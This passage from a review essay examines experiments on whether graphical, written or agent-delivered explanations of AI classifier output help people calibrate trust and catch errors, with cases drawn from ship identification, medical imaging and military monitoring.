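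The kind of explanation affected understanding most. Rules were best at conveying which factors mattered, while people who saw the changes that would have altered the prediction understood the classifier about as well as people who saw no explanation. Format had more effect on trust, and participants found the graphical versions more trustworthy. The clinicians had the opposite preference, but bars showing named factors are much easier to interpret than a patch of colour on an X-ray. The graphical versions also included a paragraph explaining the bars.

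*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which a graph improved trust calibration and performance slightly more than a "textual" description. But according to the original paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), the "textual" description was a table. A table arranges information by location, as a diagram does, so the small difference between the two formats is little evidence of how pictures compare with written sentences.

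### A firefighting robot

A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology offers weak evidence in favour of text. In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, Pietroianu (2024) had 40 people supervise a simulated robot that searched 14 offices in a burning building. The robot calculated how morally sensitive each situation was, using facts such as the number of victims and how fast the smoke was spreading. It made some decisions itself and passed others to the person, who could also take over from the robot. Half of the participants saw the calculation as a bar chart, and the other half read the same information as text.

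| Average result | Bar chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Trust in its morals (0–7) | 5.05 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Interventions per person | 0.80 | 1.10 |

Pietroianu concludes that text can improve both trust and supervision, but did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that only the difference in trust in the robot's ability would pass a conventional significance test. The result for moral trust depends on a few very low ratings in the bar chart group, whose median rating was slightly higher than the text group's (6.00 compared with 5.94).

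Even before they saw any explanation, people in the text group had more education and were more inclined to trust technology than people in the chart group. Pietroianu acknowledges that these differences could have affected the results, and that the chart group took part first, so participants were not randomly assigned to a format.

Even a reliable rise in interventions would have been hard to interpret, because intervening is good supervision only when the robot has made a mistake, and the thesis does not separate those interventions from the rest. Both groups averaged about one intervention per person, so one or two unusually active people could have produced the difference.

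### Explanations from language models

Newer experiments use large language models, which can write longer and more specific explanations than the X-ray system's generator. The results of these experiments range from a large improvement in decisions to no improvement.

The strongest result in favour of text comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, after seeing an AI system's answer. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the system's probabilities or an explanation written by either an expert or a language model.

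| Support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike the text in the X-ray experiment, the language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and recover from wrong ones. Greater willingness to agree cannot explain both effects. Participants also rated these explanations most favourably, so their preferences matched their performance here.

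The figures in the table are consistent with an AI system that was right on 60% of the questions, so a person who always copied its answer would have scored 60%. Only the group with the language model's explanations beat that score. People who saw the answer alone rejected more than a third of the system's correct answers, which left a lot of room for an explanation to help.

An LSAT explanation can also contain the solution to the problem, so a reader can follow the argument and notice an invalid step. When a sentence describes something in an X-ray, the reader has to find it in the picture, and someone who can't find it may believe the sentence anyway.

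*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports results closer to those from the X-rays. Participants saw AI predictions with explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. They did not improve average accuracy or help people judge how confident to be. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable.

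*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, compared explanations of an AI system's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and a plain numerical confidence figure. Participants found the written explanations helpful, particularly when the system's advice was correct or highly confident, which may be when people need them least.

### Adding words to a picture

Text can also explain how to read a graphical explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven displays, including a heatmap of a circuit board and several kinds of chart. Participants saw every display twice, once alone and once beside an explanation from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

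After each display, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Understanding rose for all seven displays, most for the circuit board (0.53 points). An earlier version of the experiment with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

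More than 50 of the 128 participants failed at least one attention or honesty check, but the increases were about the same among the 75 who passed. The larger problem is that the experiment did not measure whether people could identify a wrong prediction, so their higher trust may not have been better calibrated.

The written explanations also contained information that the pictures did not, because the language model was told to include any relevant improvements in accuracy from the original research. The circuit board explanation, for example, included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure could increase a reader's trust in the system without improving their understanding of the heatmap.

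Truss and colleagues found that people whose understanding ratings rose also tended to report more trust. In their analysis, almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in understanding. This fits the idea that people trusted the system because they understood it, but the same person gave both ratings for the same page, so someone who liked the text could have rated it higher on both.

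Adding the text increased the time people spent on a page by only about 5%, which was not a reliable difference. The circuit board explanation is roughly 200 words long, so an average reader would need about 50 seconds for it. That would be a 5% increase only if people spent more than a quarter of an hour on the page without text. They probably skimmed the explanation, or read it instead of puzzling over the picture. In the second case, text could save time for people who find heatmaps confusing, but not for operators who already know how to read them.

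### What reviews of many experiments add

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier experiments, should help when individual experiments disagree, but the available reviews mostly address whether explanations work at all. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations improved people's performance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as showing that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond what AI predictions achieve alone.

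Both findings can be true, because a person who receives a label and an explanation may do better than someone working unaided but no better than someone who receives only the label. In that case, the gain comes from the label. The comparison with the label alone is the relevant one for a designer who already has a working classifier and is deciding what to show beside its labels.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, 20 of which concerned explanations. Several of these found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps accompanied difficult visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down or did not increase trust, and that showing several kinds at once increased mental effort.

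The review describes these results without combining them into an average effect, so it cannot show whether pictures or text work better. The question is hard to answer from published research because 24 of the 33 studies measured trust only by self-report. The X-ray and driving experiments both show that participants can favour a format that leads to worse decisions or predictions. Abramson and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations help people distinguish reliable from unreliable output, instead of whether they increase trust.

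### Task, expertise and wording

The results conflict much less when grouped by what the researchers measured. Text did well in ratings of trust, satisfaction or usefulness in the X-ray, driving and firefighting experiments. When researchers measured decisions or predictions, text did worse than a tree for the car and worse than heatmaps when the X-ray suggestions were wrong. The LSAT experiment is the clear exception, but it didn't compare text with a graphical explanation, unless the probabilities were shown graphically.

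The task probably explains the exception. Text seems to work best when the reader can check it with the information at hand. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument. On a clear day, a ship operator can check "gun turret forward" almost as easily by looking at the foredeck. In haze, the operator is like the clinician who cannot tell whether a shadow is really there. Text may therefore be most persuasive when it is hardest to verify. An experiment could test this by showing the same sentences with clear and blurred pictures of ships.

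Expertise should also matter, because an expert can check more. The X-ray experiment left out specialist radiologists, who might have rejected some of the misleading sentences. Experience with graphical explanations matters too. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained more understanding and trust from the added text than frequent users did. An operator who sees heatmaps every day is more like a frequent user, so a written guide may help less after the first few weeks than results from newcomers suggest.

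General experience with AI had a different effect. People who frequently used AI systems gained more trust from the text than people who rarely used them. "Expertise" therefore includes at least knowledge of the subject, the ability to read the display and familiarity with AI, and each may affect an operator differently.

Wording can matter as much as format. The expert and the language model both wrote explanations for the LSAT questions, but accuracy was 17 points higher with the language model's explanations. *XAI Show and Tell* (Morrison and Perer, 2022) reports a pilot with 16 people that varied how assertive the text was. Participants decided whether to accept an AI system's labels for four birds, and two of the labels were wrong. Some participants read explanations with openings such as "This is definitely a Ringed Kingfisher because", while others read more cautious versions.

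People accepted correct labels more often with the assertive wording (p = 0.03). They did slightly worse with it when the label was wrong, though four birds are far too few to measure this well. If the pattern holds, it would again mean that assertive text makes people more willing to agree but no better at spotting mistakes.

Morrison and Perer also showed everyone photographs of similar birds, and found no significant difference between the photographs and the text. But of the 12 people who stated a preference, seven chose the photographs, four wanted both and one chose the text. The clinicians, by contrast, had ranked heatmaps last. Non-experts can easily compare birds, like the leaves in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but with a heatmap they have to work out why a region matters. People who prefer text to heatmaps may therefore still prefer other kinds of pictures to text.

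For the ship operator, these results favour a short reason that names something visible, with an outline around that part of the ship. For example, "Possible gun turret forward; stern hidden by haze" gives the operator one thing to check and one reason for doubt, while "This is definitely a warship" gives them nothing to check. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of sentence with a marked picture, so the advantage of the first is a prediction from the X-ray and LSAT results.

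## Experiments on agents with a face or a voice

An agent usually speaks the same words a text explanation would contain, so any advantage must come from how it presents them. In most experiments, adding a face raised people's stated trust slightly or not at all and rarely changed what they did. In one experiment, a voice greatly improved decisions, but only when its tone indicated which advice was wrong.

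### Two accounts of human-like cues

According to social-response theory, people treat computers as if they were human. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argued that people apply these rules without thinking, and gave gender stereotypes as an example. On this account, an operator who sees a face or hears a human voice will assume that the classifier has human-like abilities and will trust it more.

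In one of the best-known experiments behind the theory, from 1994, a computer taught people some facts, tested them, and displayed messages praising its own teaching. People who then rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to give higher ratings out of politeness to the computer. But each group had only ten people. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7.

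Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. Alternatively, participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers are connected. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people gradually learn separate social habits for machines. If Heyselaar or the revised theory is right, an operator who works with an agent every day may stop reacting to it as a person.

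Carter and colleagues propose a different account, the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, in which an operator predicts how well the system will perform, sees the result and adjusts the next prediction. Trust grows when the predictions come true. A human-like feature therefore improves calibration only if it gives information that helps the operator predict failures. A pleasant face might raise trust at first, but unexpected mistakes would soon reverse the effect.

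An experiment can test the two accounts against each other by using a voice that sounds human but gives no clue to the system's mistakes. Social-response theory predicts that people will trust this voice more than a flat one, while the expectation model predicts that they will be no better at deciding which advice to accept.

### The periscope experiment

Carter and colleagues tested these predictions with their ship simulator. They recruited 98 students and analysed the results of 93. Each student judged 96 pictures, one for each combination of two classes of ship, eight headings, two distances and three levels of visibility (clear, haze and fog). A system called SAM gave the class and heading of each ship. Its advice was right for 48 ships, and for the other 48 either the class or the heading was wrong, but not both. Students accepted the advice or entered their own answer, and then learned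 whether they were right.

SAM appeared either as a robot's face or as a camera lens like the one in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To choose the face, the researchers had 50 online workers compare ten robots and pick the ones that looked more competent and trustworthy. The voice was flat, randomly inflected or informative. The informative voice fell in pitch on both the class and the heading when the advice was right, and rose on whichever part was wrong. The randomly inflected voice always rose on one part and fell on the other, regardless of which parts were right.

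| | d′ | Stated trust | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | Rated human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera eye | 2.87 | 4.93 | 5.17 | 1.56 |
| Robot face | 3.06 | 4.93 | 5.36 | 1.46 |
| Flat voice | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 0.93 |
| Random inflection | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 1.65 |
| Informative inflection | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 2.02 |

These d′ values are easier to compare as percentages. An operator with a d′ of 2.06 who is equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice accepts about 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice. With a d′ of 4.54, the figures are about 99% and 1%. Out of 48 pieces of wrong advice, the first operator would accept about seven and the second at most one. By the same calculation, operators would accept 94% of the right advice with the face and 92% with the eye, a difference few would notice.

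Carter and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. For d′, the data favoured no difference between the face and the eye by 3.7 to 1, which is modest evidence. The evidence that the informative voice beat the other two was overwhelming.

The random voice gives stronger evidence against the social account than the face does. Students rated it more human-like than the flat voice, but their d′ was almost the same with both voices, so sounding human did not help them decide which advice to accept.

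The results for stated trust are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports decisive evidence that the informative voice did better than both other voices on the trust measures. But on the trust questionnaire, the data favoured a difference between the informative and random voices by only 1.2 to 1. The data were also inconclusive on whether students trusted the random voice more than the flat one. A human-sounding voice may therefore have raised stated trust a little without improving decisions, which would be consistent with social-response theory.

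### Why the informative voice did so well

The informative voice rose every time the advice was wrong and never when it was right. A student could therefore have accepted or rejected all 96 pieces of advice correctly without looking at a ship. When the voice rose on the class, the student could also have inferred the correct class, because there were only two.

No real classifier can identify exactly which of its labels are wrong. Suppose a voice rises for 80% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. An operator who relies only on the voice has a d′ of 1.68, which is lower than the 2.06 that students achieved with the flat voice. To benefit from the voice, the operator would have to combine its tone with their own view of the ship, and the experiment did not test whether people can do this. Fog makes the problem worse because a real classifier may be overconfident there, whereas in the experiment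 SAM was always wrong in fog and the informative voice always gave a warning.

The weather also predicted SAM's mistakes. SAM's advice was right for every ship in clear weather, half of those in haze and none in fog, and the researchers told all the students that it was less reliable in poor visibility. A student who accepted everything in clear weather, rejected everything in fog and chose at random in haze would have accepted, on average, 40 of the 48 right answers and 8 of the 48 wrong ones. That gives a d′ of 1.93, only slightly below the scores with the flat and random voices.

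In the remaining cases, whether SAM was right depended on distance. SAM was right for 67% of near ships, or 32 out of 48. Sixteen of those correct answers were in clear weather, so SAM must have been right about all 16 near ships in haze. It was right for 33% of far ships, and the same calculation shows that none of those correct answers were in haze. Operators could therefore have used a simple rule that worked every time, accepting SAM's advice in clear weather and, in haze, only when the ship was near.

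So the picture of the ship already contained everything students needed to decide whether to accept the advice. The voice mainly made this information easy to use, much as a diagram can save a reader from searching a text. This is a problem for the expectation model, which predicted that students would improve only with the informative voice because the other voices gave them nothing to learn from. All the students could have learned the rule from 96 ships with immediate feedback, but most apparently did not.

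The evidence on learning is weak. With the informative voice, d′ rose from 3.16 over the first 16 ships to 3.85 over the last 16. With the flat voice, it rose from 1.63 to 2.13, which could be due to chance. Carter and colleagues found strong evidence of improvement only in the informative group, but their overall analysis favoured a model in which learning did not differ between the voices.

The groups also differed in training. Only students with the informative voice learned that its tone expressed certainty or doubt, and they had to practise telling the two tones apart before they could start. An operator without this training might take much longer to work out what the tone meant, or might never notice it.

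The experiment also had no group that received the same warning in another form. A red border or the printed word "unsure" could have marked the wrong part of the advice just as precisely. According to the expectation model, a warning in any medium will improve calibration. Carter and colleagues argue that tone of voice is an efficient and natural way to express doubt, but they did not test whether it works better than a visual warning.

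The experiment also does not allow a comparison of speech with graphics or text, because icons and arrows on the screen repeated SAM's advice in every group. Students therefore did not need to listen for the class or heading. SAM gave no reasons for its advice, so the informative voice indicated the level of confidence but did not explain why the classifier chose its label.

### A weak test of the face

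Students rated the robot's face no more human-like than the camera eye, although the experiment relied on the face seeming more human-like. Carter and colleagues suspected that people need something to compare a face with before they can rate it. They showed both pictures to another 17 people, who rated the face as much more human-like.

This suggests that the pictures differed, but not that the difference affected the students. An operator normally works with one agent and does not compare it with another. If people who see only the face do not find it especially human-like, they have little reason to respond to it socially, and the experiment provides little evidence about faces that do seem human.

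The camera-eye version also had human features, since the system in every group had a man's name and spoke in a recorded human voice, lightly altered to sound robotic. Under social-response theory, people might react strongly to any of these versions, so the face would add little. A silent system with no name would have been a better comparison.

### A virtual presenter for a speech classifier

In *Let me explain!*, Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2020) tested a more lifelike agent. Sixty participants each spoke ten English words for a classifier to recognise. The classifier had never been trained on two of the words, so it was certain to get those wrong.

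After each word, everyone saw the label, the classifier's confidence and a heatmap laid over a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Software made the heatmap by greying out random patches of the spectrogram and fitting a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. Green patches supported the label and red ones counted against it.

The agent, a woman called Gloria, commented on the system's confidence ("The system was pretty sure you said seven!") and on which speech sounds had mattered most. One group read her comments in a separate window, another heard them, and a third heard them from an animated figure that moved its lips and gestured. The fourth group saw only the heatmaps.

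Average trust was 4.48 without the agent Gloria, 4.89 with her printed comments, 5.12 with her voice and 5.42 with her voice and body. Weitz and colleagues had predicted this order, and a test for a steady upward trend supported the prediction.

A large difference between the two end groups can produce a significant trend even if some of the steps between them are not real. With 15 people in each group, the individual steps are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the visible agent clearly beat no agent, but its advantages over text (0.53) and over voice alone (0.30) could both be due to chance.

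People without Gloria also received no comments, so some of their lower trust may have come from lacking the words rather than the agent. Truss and colleagues found that adding printed explanations to pictures raised stated trust without an agent. The comparison between printed and spoken comments is fairer because the words were the same, although people could ignore a separate window more easily than a voice.

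The visible agent also pointed at the spectrogram, which participants said helped draw their attention to the heatmap. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* that robots and virtual agents can also direct attention with their gaze. Directing an operator's attention is useful, but an arrow or outline can do this too, and it covers less of the screen than a body.

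The visible agent's advantage was less consistent in other ratings. People who only heard Gloria gave her the highest average scores for being trustworthy, likeable and easy to understand, while those who also saw her gave her the highest average score for helpfulness. Ratings of the heatmaps did not differ reliably between the groups.

The largest limitation for monitoring work is that participants knew which word they had spoken, so they could see at once whether each label was right and never had to decide whether to accept it. The classifier was also the same for everyone, so higher trust did not reflect a better classifier. Weitz and colleagues showed that an agent can make people feel more trusting, but they did not test whether it helps people catch the classifier's mistakes.

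### How much difference a face makes

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) combined 25 experiments on computer interfaces with and without human-like faces. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in the results. For two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A person using the interface with a face would have a better result than a person using it without one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the face made no difference.

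The effects were larger in questionnaires and interviews than in behaviour such as task performance. Adding a face mattered more than making it more realistic. According to Carter and colleagues, the meta-analysis also raises the possibility that participants partly gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who sees a new animated face on a screen can easily guess what the experiment is about.

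Most of these experiments are over twenty years old, and Weitz and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found no effect on trust because its agents looked too crude. Better animation might produce larger effects now, but the benefit of realism in the meta-analysis was small, which gives no particular reason to expect this.

Later results vary. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an image classification system more when it had a human face or an avatar. In another, a photograph of a young doctor increased trust in a medical app among younger people but not older ones. Human-like features did not change how people behaved with a bomb disposal robot or a drone that looked for potholes. People found the face of one industrial robot distracting.

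Research on robots is more favourable. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, which found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on perceived trust. However, a robot in the same room may affect people more than a face on a monitoring screen.

An effect as small as the one Yee and colleagues found is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of a third of a standard deviation, researchers need about 150 people per group. The periscope experiment had fewer than 50 people with each appearance, so it could easily have missed a small benefit of the face. But the informative voice improved d′ by roughly two standard deviations compared with the flat one, so a designer would gain far more from a reliable warning than from a face, even if the face did have a small effect.

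### A cartoon that shrugs

A human-like figure can give a warning without speaking. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol that showed when an automated car was uncertain, which Carter and colleagues describe as a shrugging cartoon character. People in a driving simulator, some with the symbol and some without, did other tasks while the car drove and had to step in when the automation failed.

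Drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, meaning they were further from crashing. They also better understood when the automation could fail, and they trusted it more. This is encouraging because higher trust alone could have made drivers less careful, but here it came with safer behaviour.

The experiment compared showing the cartoon with showing no symbol, so it cannot separate the effect of the human figure from the effect of the information it conveyed. A question mark might have worked just as well. *Automation Transparency*, another driving simulator study, found that information about uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust, and that they adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty. A shrug may be less suited to showing several levels, because an operator would have to judge whether one shrug looked more doubtful than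 another.

A shrugging figure would take up little space, and the ship operator would not have to spend time listening to it. Most people probably understand a shrug on first sight, which is an advantage over an unfamiliar icon. This advantage should shrink once operators have learned what an amber border means.

### Newer work on bodies, voices and conversation

Haresamudram and colleagues had enough participants to detect a small effect on trust. They analysed answers from 785 people who each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto. The assistant was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and it had one of four voices, from basic synthetic speech to a real person's voice.

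Neither the body nor the voice reliably changed trust once the researchers excluded one voice that many participants found unpleasant or unclear. The voices changed how human-like the assistant seemed. The body had a smaller effect on this, and people unexpectedly rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot.

These results fit the periscope experiment but have different limits. Participants watched someone else plan a holiday, and Otto made no mistakes, so they had no bad advice to distinguish from good. Trust was already high in every group, which left less room for a face or a better voice to raise it.

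Haresamudram and colleagues argue that their results support social-response theory. Both the speaker and the robot could talk and carry out tasks, which may have been enough for people to treat them socially. The same argument would explain why SAM's face made no difference. It also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can interpret either a difference or no difference as support. The argument gives designers no reason to add a face to a system that already speaks.

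*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured decisions, not just trust. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcomes of dates with advice from a panel of three AI systems. Making the panel human-like, by giving the advisers photographs, names and a conversational style, did not significantly change accuracy in any of the three tasks. However, only about 30 people did each task with the human-like panel, and the researchers compared them with participants from an earlier experiment, so the result cannot rule out a moderate effect.

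Conversation may have a stronger influence than appearance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications with help from an AI system. Participants first decided alone, then saw the system's prediction and could change their answer. Some explored explanations on a dashboard, while others asked for them in a chat. The explanations covered, for example, which facts about the applicant mattered most and what change would have reversed the prediction.

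People who used the chat understood the system somewhat better and trusted it more, but He and colleagues describe these improvements as limited. Both groups over-relied on the system. Over-reliance increased when a large language model powered the chat, which let people ask questions freely and receive fluent answers. He and colleagues think the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning they believed they understood the system better than they did.

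This resembles the chest X-ray experiment, in which fluent sentences led clinicians to accept more wrong suggestions. An agent that answers questions could make the problem worse if operators take a good conversation as a sign of a good classifier. Participants in the experiment by Weitz and colleagues said they wanted to ask Gloria questions, but this may be another requested feature that doesn't improve people's decisions.

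### No direct comparison of graphics, text and an agent

A search, mostly of papers from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment that gave people the same content as a graphic, as text and through an agent, though an older one may exist. Weitz and colleagues came closest, but everyone in their experiment saw the heatmap, and Gloria's comments added information to it. The experiment compared ways of presenting those comments and did not test a graphic against text or a speaking face.

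*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven explanation formats with no explanation. A virtual agent helped 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short passages. The formats included a flow chart, a table of probabilities, a sentence naming the most important feature, and examples of similar cases. People rated the sentences and examples as more explanatory than the probabilities, but explanations did not change how often they followed the agent's advice. Every group saw the same agent, so the study could not measure the effect of the agent itself.

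*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment without agents. In it, 213 people received visual, rule-based or ordinary-language explanations of the results of optimisation software. All three formats increased trust compared with no explanation, and trust did not differ reliably between them.

In a direct comparison, every operator would get the same label, probability and reason. One group would see them as a bar and an outline on the ship, another would read them in a sentence, and others would hear that sentence with or without a face. If the agent's tone varied with the classifier's confidence, the silent displays would need a matching signal, such as a border that turned amber at the confidence level where the tone changed. Researchers would measure d′ and assessment time as well as trust.

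With four groups of 150 people, they would also need 600 participants, which is probably more trained operators than any navy would release for an experiment. Students could take part instead, but their results would not show whether the face still mattered to someone who had worked with it for a year.

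## Simulated monitoring of vehicles, sensors and patients

In most experiments described so far, people judged one image at a time and had no other work. A monitoring operator also has to choose which labels to check while new ones keep arriving. Researchers have simulated this work with ships, robots, missiles, underwater vehicles and hospital patients. Explanations often improved performance without raising workload ratings, but the displays usually differed in content as well as format.

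### What monitoring adds to judging one image

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), twelve people supervised a simulated system that labelled satellite data as showing troop movements or not. Two labels appeared every 30 seconds. In that time, participants could open a label to see the images behind it and a statement of the system's confidence. They could also pick two places on a map for the satellites to photograph next.

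Someone who opened both labels and read 25 words about each would spend almost 13 of the 30 seconds reading. Clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment, who had no second task, took about 40 seconds per image. An explanation can therefore fail in monitoring work because the operator never opens it.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when there is no alert. If a display flags doubtful ships, the operator complies by checking a flagged ship and relies on the display by leaving the others alone. Experiments with single images provide little evidence about this kind of reliance, because participants have to respond to every label.

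Real classifiers may also make mistakes far less often than simulated ones. The satellite system got 16% of the labels wrong in some sessions and 33% in others. Such high rates let researchers observe enough mistakes in a practical amount of time. If a classifier made one mistake in a hundred labels and a participant needed 25 seconds for each label, researchers would need about 1,800 labels, or twelve and a half hours of work, to see how that person handles 18 mistakes.

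### Three levels of transparency

Many of these simulations use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. "Agent" here means any software that acts on its own, with or without a face. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has three matching levels of information about the software, which a ship display could present like this:

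| Level | Information for the operator | Drawn | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system is doing | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | A red ship symbol | "Warship" |
| 2. Why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | An outline around the foredeck | "Possible gun turret forward" |
| 3. What it expects next | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | A projected course that fades where it is uncertain | "Will probably turn north" |

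Operators may not need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, a proposed action and its likely outcome could be enough without the reasons. They don't expect more transparency to always increase trust, because someone who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They do expect extra information to increase workload, although a well-integrated display or software that works out the likely outcomes for the operator could offset this.

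The model defines each level by its content, so a designer can present any level as graphics or text. When researchers add a written reason to a coloured icon, they add both level 2 information and text, and either could cause an improvement.

### Icons for a robot and for several vehicles

Cha and colleagues review a series of experiments on a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Participants watched a simulation of the robot moving along a route. In the first experiment, the level 1 display showed the state of the robot's fuel, sensors and other resources on green, yellow or red backgrounds. Level 2 added map icons for conditions such as enemy fire and rough ground, with a red ring around those that hampered the robot. Level 3 added predicted resource losses, with uncertain ones in faded colours.

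Participants trusted the robot most when they saw levels 1 and 2. Level 3 removed this advantage. There were no major differences in situation awareness or workload.

The second experiment used a redesigned display, with a small group of icons that people could read at a glance, and separated predictions from uncertainty. This time, trust and situation awareness were higher with all three levels than with only level 1 or levels 1 and 2. Workload again did not differ. But when the display also showed which predictions were uncertain, the gains in trust and awareness disappeared.

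Cha and colleagues suggest that showing uncertainty may have helped participants calibrate their trust. Lower trust could be a good sign if the predictions were unreliable, but better calibration doesn't explain why the gain in awareness disappeared too. The faded squares may just have been hard to interpret.

Showing uncertainty worked better in experiments on planning for several unmanned vehicles. Software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. In three of eight trials, new information that the software lacked made plan B better. In the first experiment, adding reasons improved performance. Adding predictions improved it little further but raised trust. In the second experiment, performance improved when the display also showed uncertainty.

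The robot's display showed uncertainty with faded icons, while the second planning display used hollow circles and yellow text that explained the cause. Participants also had two minutes for each plan, which left time to read. A few words of explanation may make an uncertainty symbol more useful to an operator, but no experiment in the review compared the symbol with and without them.

The layout of the planning display also changed. The first version stacked pie charts vertically, so participants had to compare the plans one feature at a time. The second placed both plans on the same scales, which fits Larkin and Simon's theory of diagrams. Cha and colleagues think the better layout mattered as well as the added information. To confirm this, researchers would have to show the same information in both layouts.

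Cha and colleagues also describe an aviation study that compared text and graphics directly. Its display showed whether an aircraft was running early or late, either in text or with graphics such as a box that turned blue for early and magenta for late. Performance was slightly higher with the graphics, which should have an advantage in showing a single, simple quantity like this.

### Identifying ships and aircraft

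Some simulations resemble the ship operator's job more closely because software suggests what an object is. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes an experiment by Helldin in which defence personnel classified targets without help, with the software's suggestion, or with its suggestion and reasoning. More transparency improved performance but increased decision time and workload. The display with reasoning contained much more information than the others, and participants thought more training would have made them faster.

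Another experiment, on identifying possible threats in air traffic, tested a display that showed uncertainty on the aircraft tracks. Red circles marked uncertain positions, and the thickness of a yellow line showed uncertainty in the sensor data. According to Cha and colleagues, participants with this display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. Chan adds that the display did not increase time or workload.

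Chan's own experiment tested 27 staff at an Australian defence research organisation who had little or no experience identifying ships. They selected ships on a simulated radar screen and decided whether each was friendly, neutral or suspect. Software recommended an answer based on data from a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensor.

In the simplest display, three coloured indicators showed whether a ship's appearance, movement and electronic signals suggested a threat. A second display added written reasons for each indicator, and a third also added written predictions. Participants judged 20 ships with each display. Six of the 20 recommendations were wrong because the software lacked information that participants could see, such as data from their own radar.

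| | Coloured indicators | With written reasons | With reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time to accept a right recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to correct a wrong recommendation | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |
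| Trust in the software's analysis (1–7) | 4.76 | 4.98 | 5.22 |

With more text, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations but did not get reliably better or worse at correcting wrong ones. The share of correct decisions, calculated from the first two rows, rose from 84% with the indicators alone to 93% with all the text. The rise in d′ was reliable only for the fullest display. Overall workload did not differ between the displays.

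In the chest X-ray experiment, text made clinicians more willing to accept suggestions but had little effect on d′. Chan's participants also became more willing to accept recommendations, but their d′ rose as well, possibly because they had their own radar to check the text against. Chan's experiment had only six wrong recommendations per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in how many of them participants caught.

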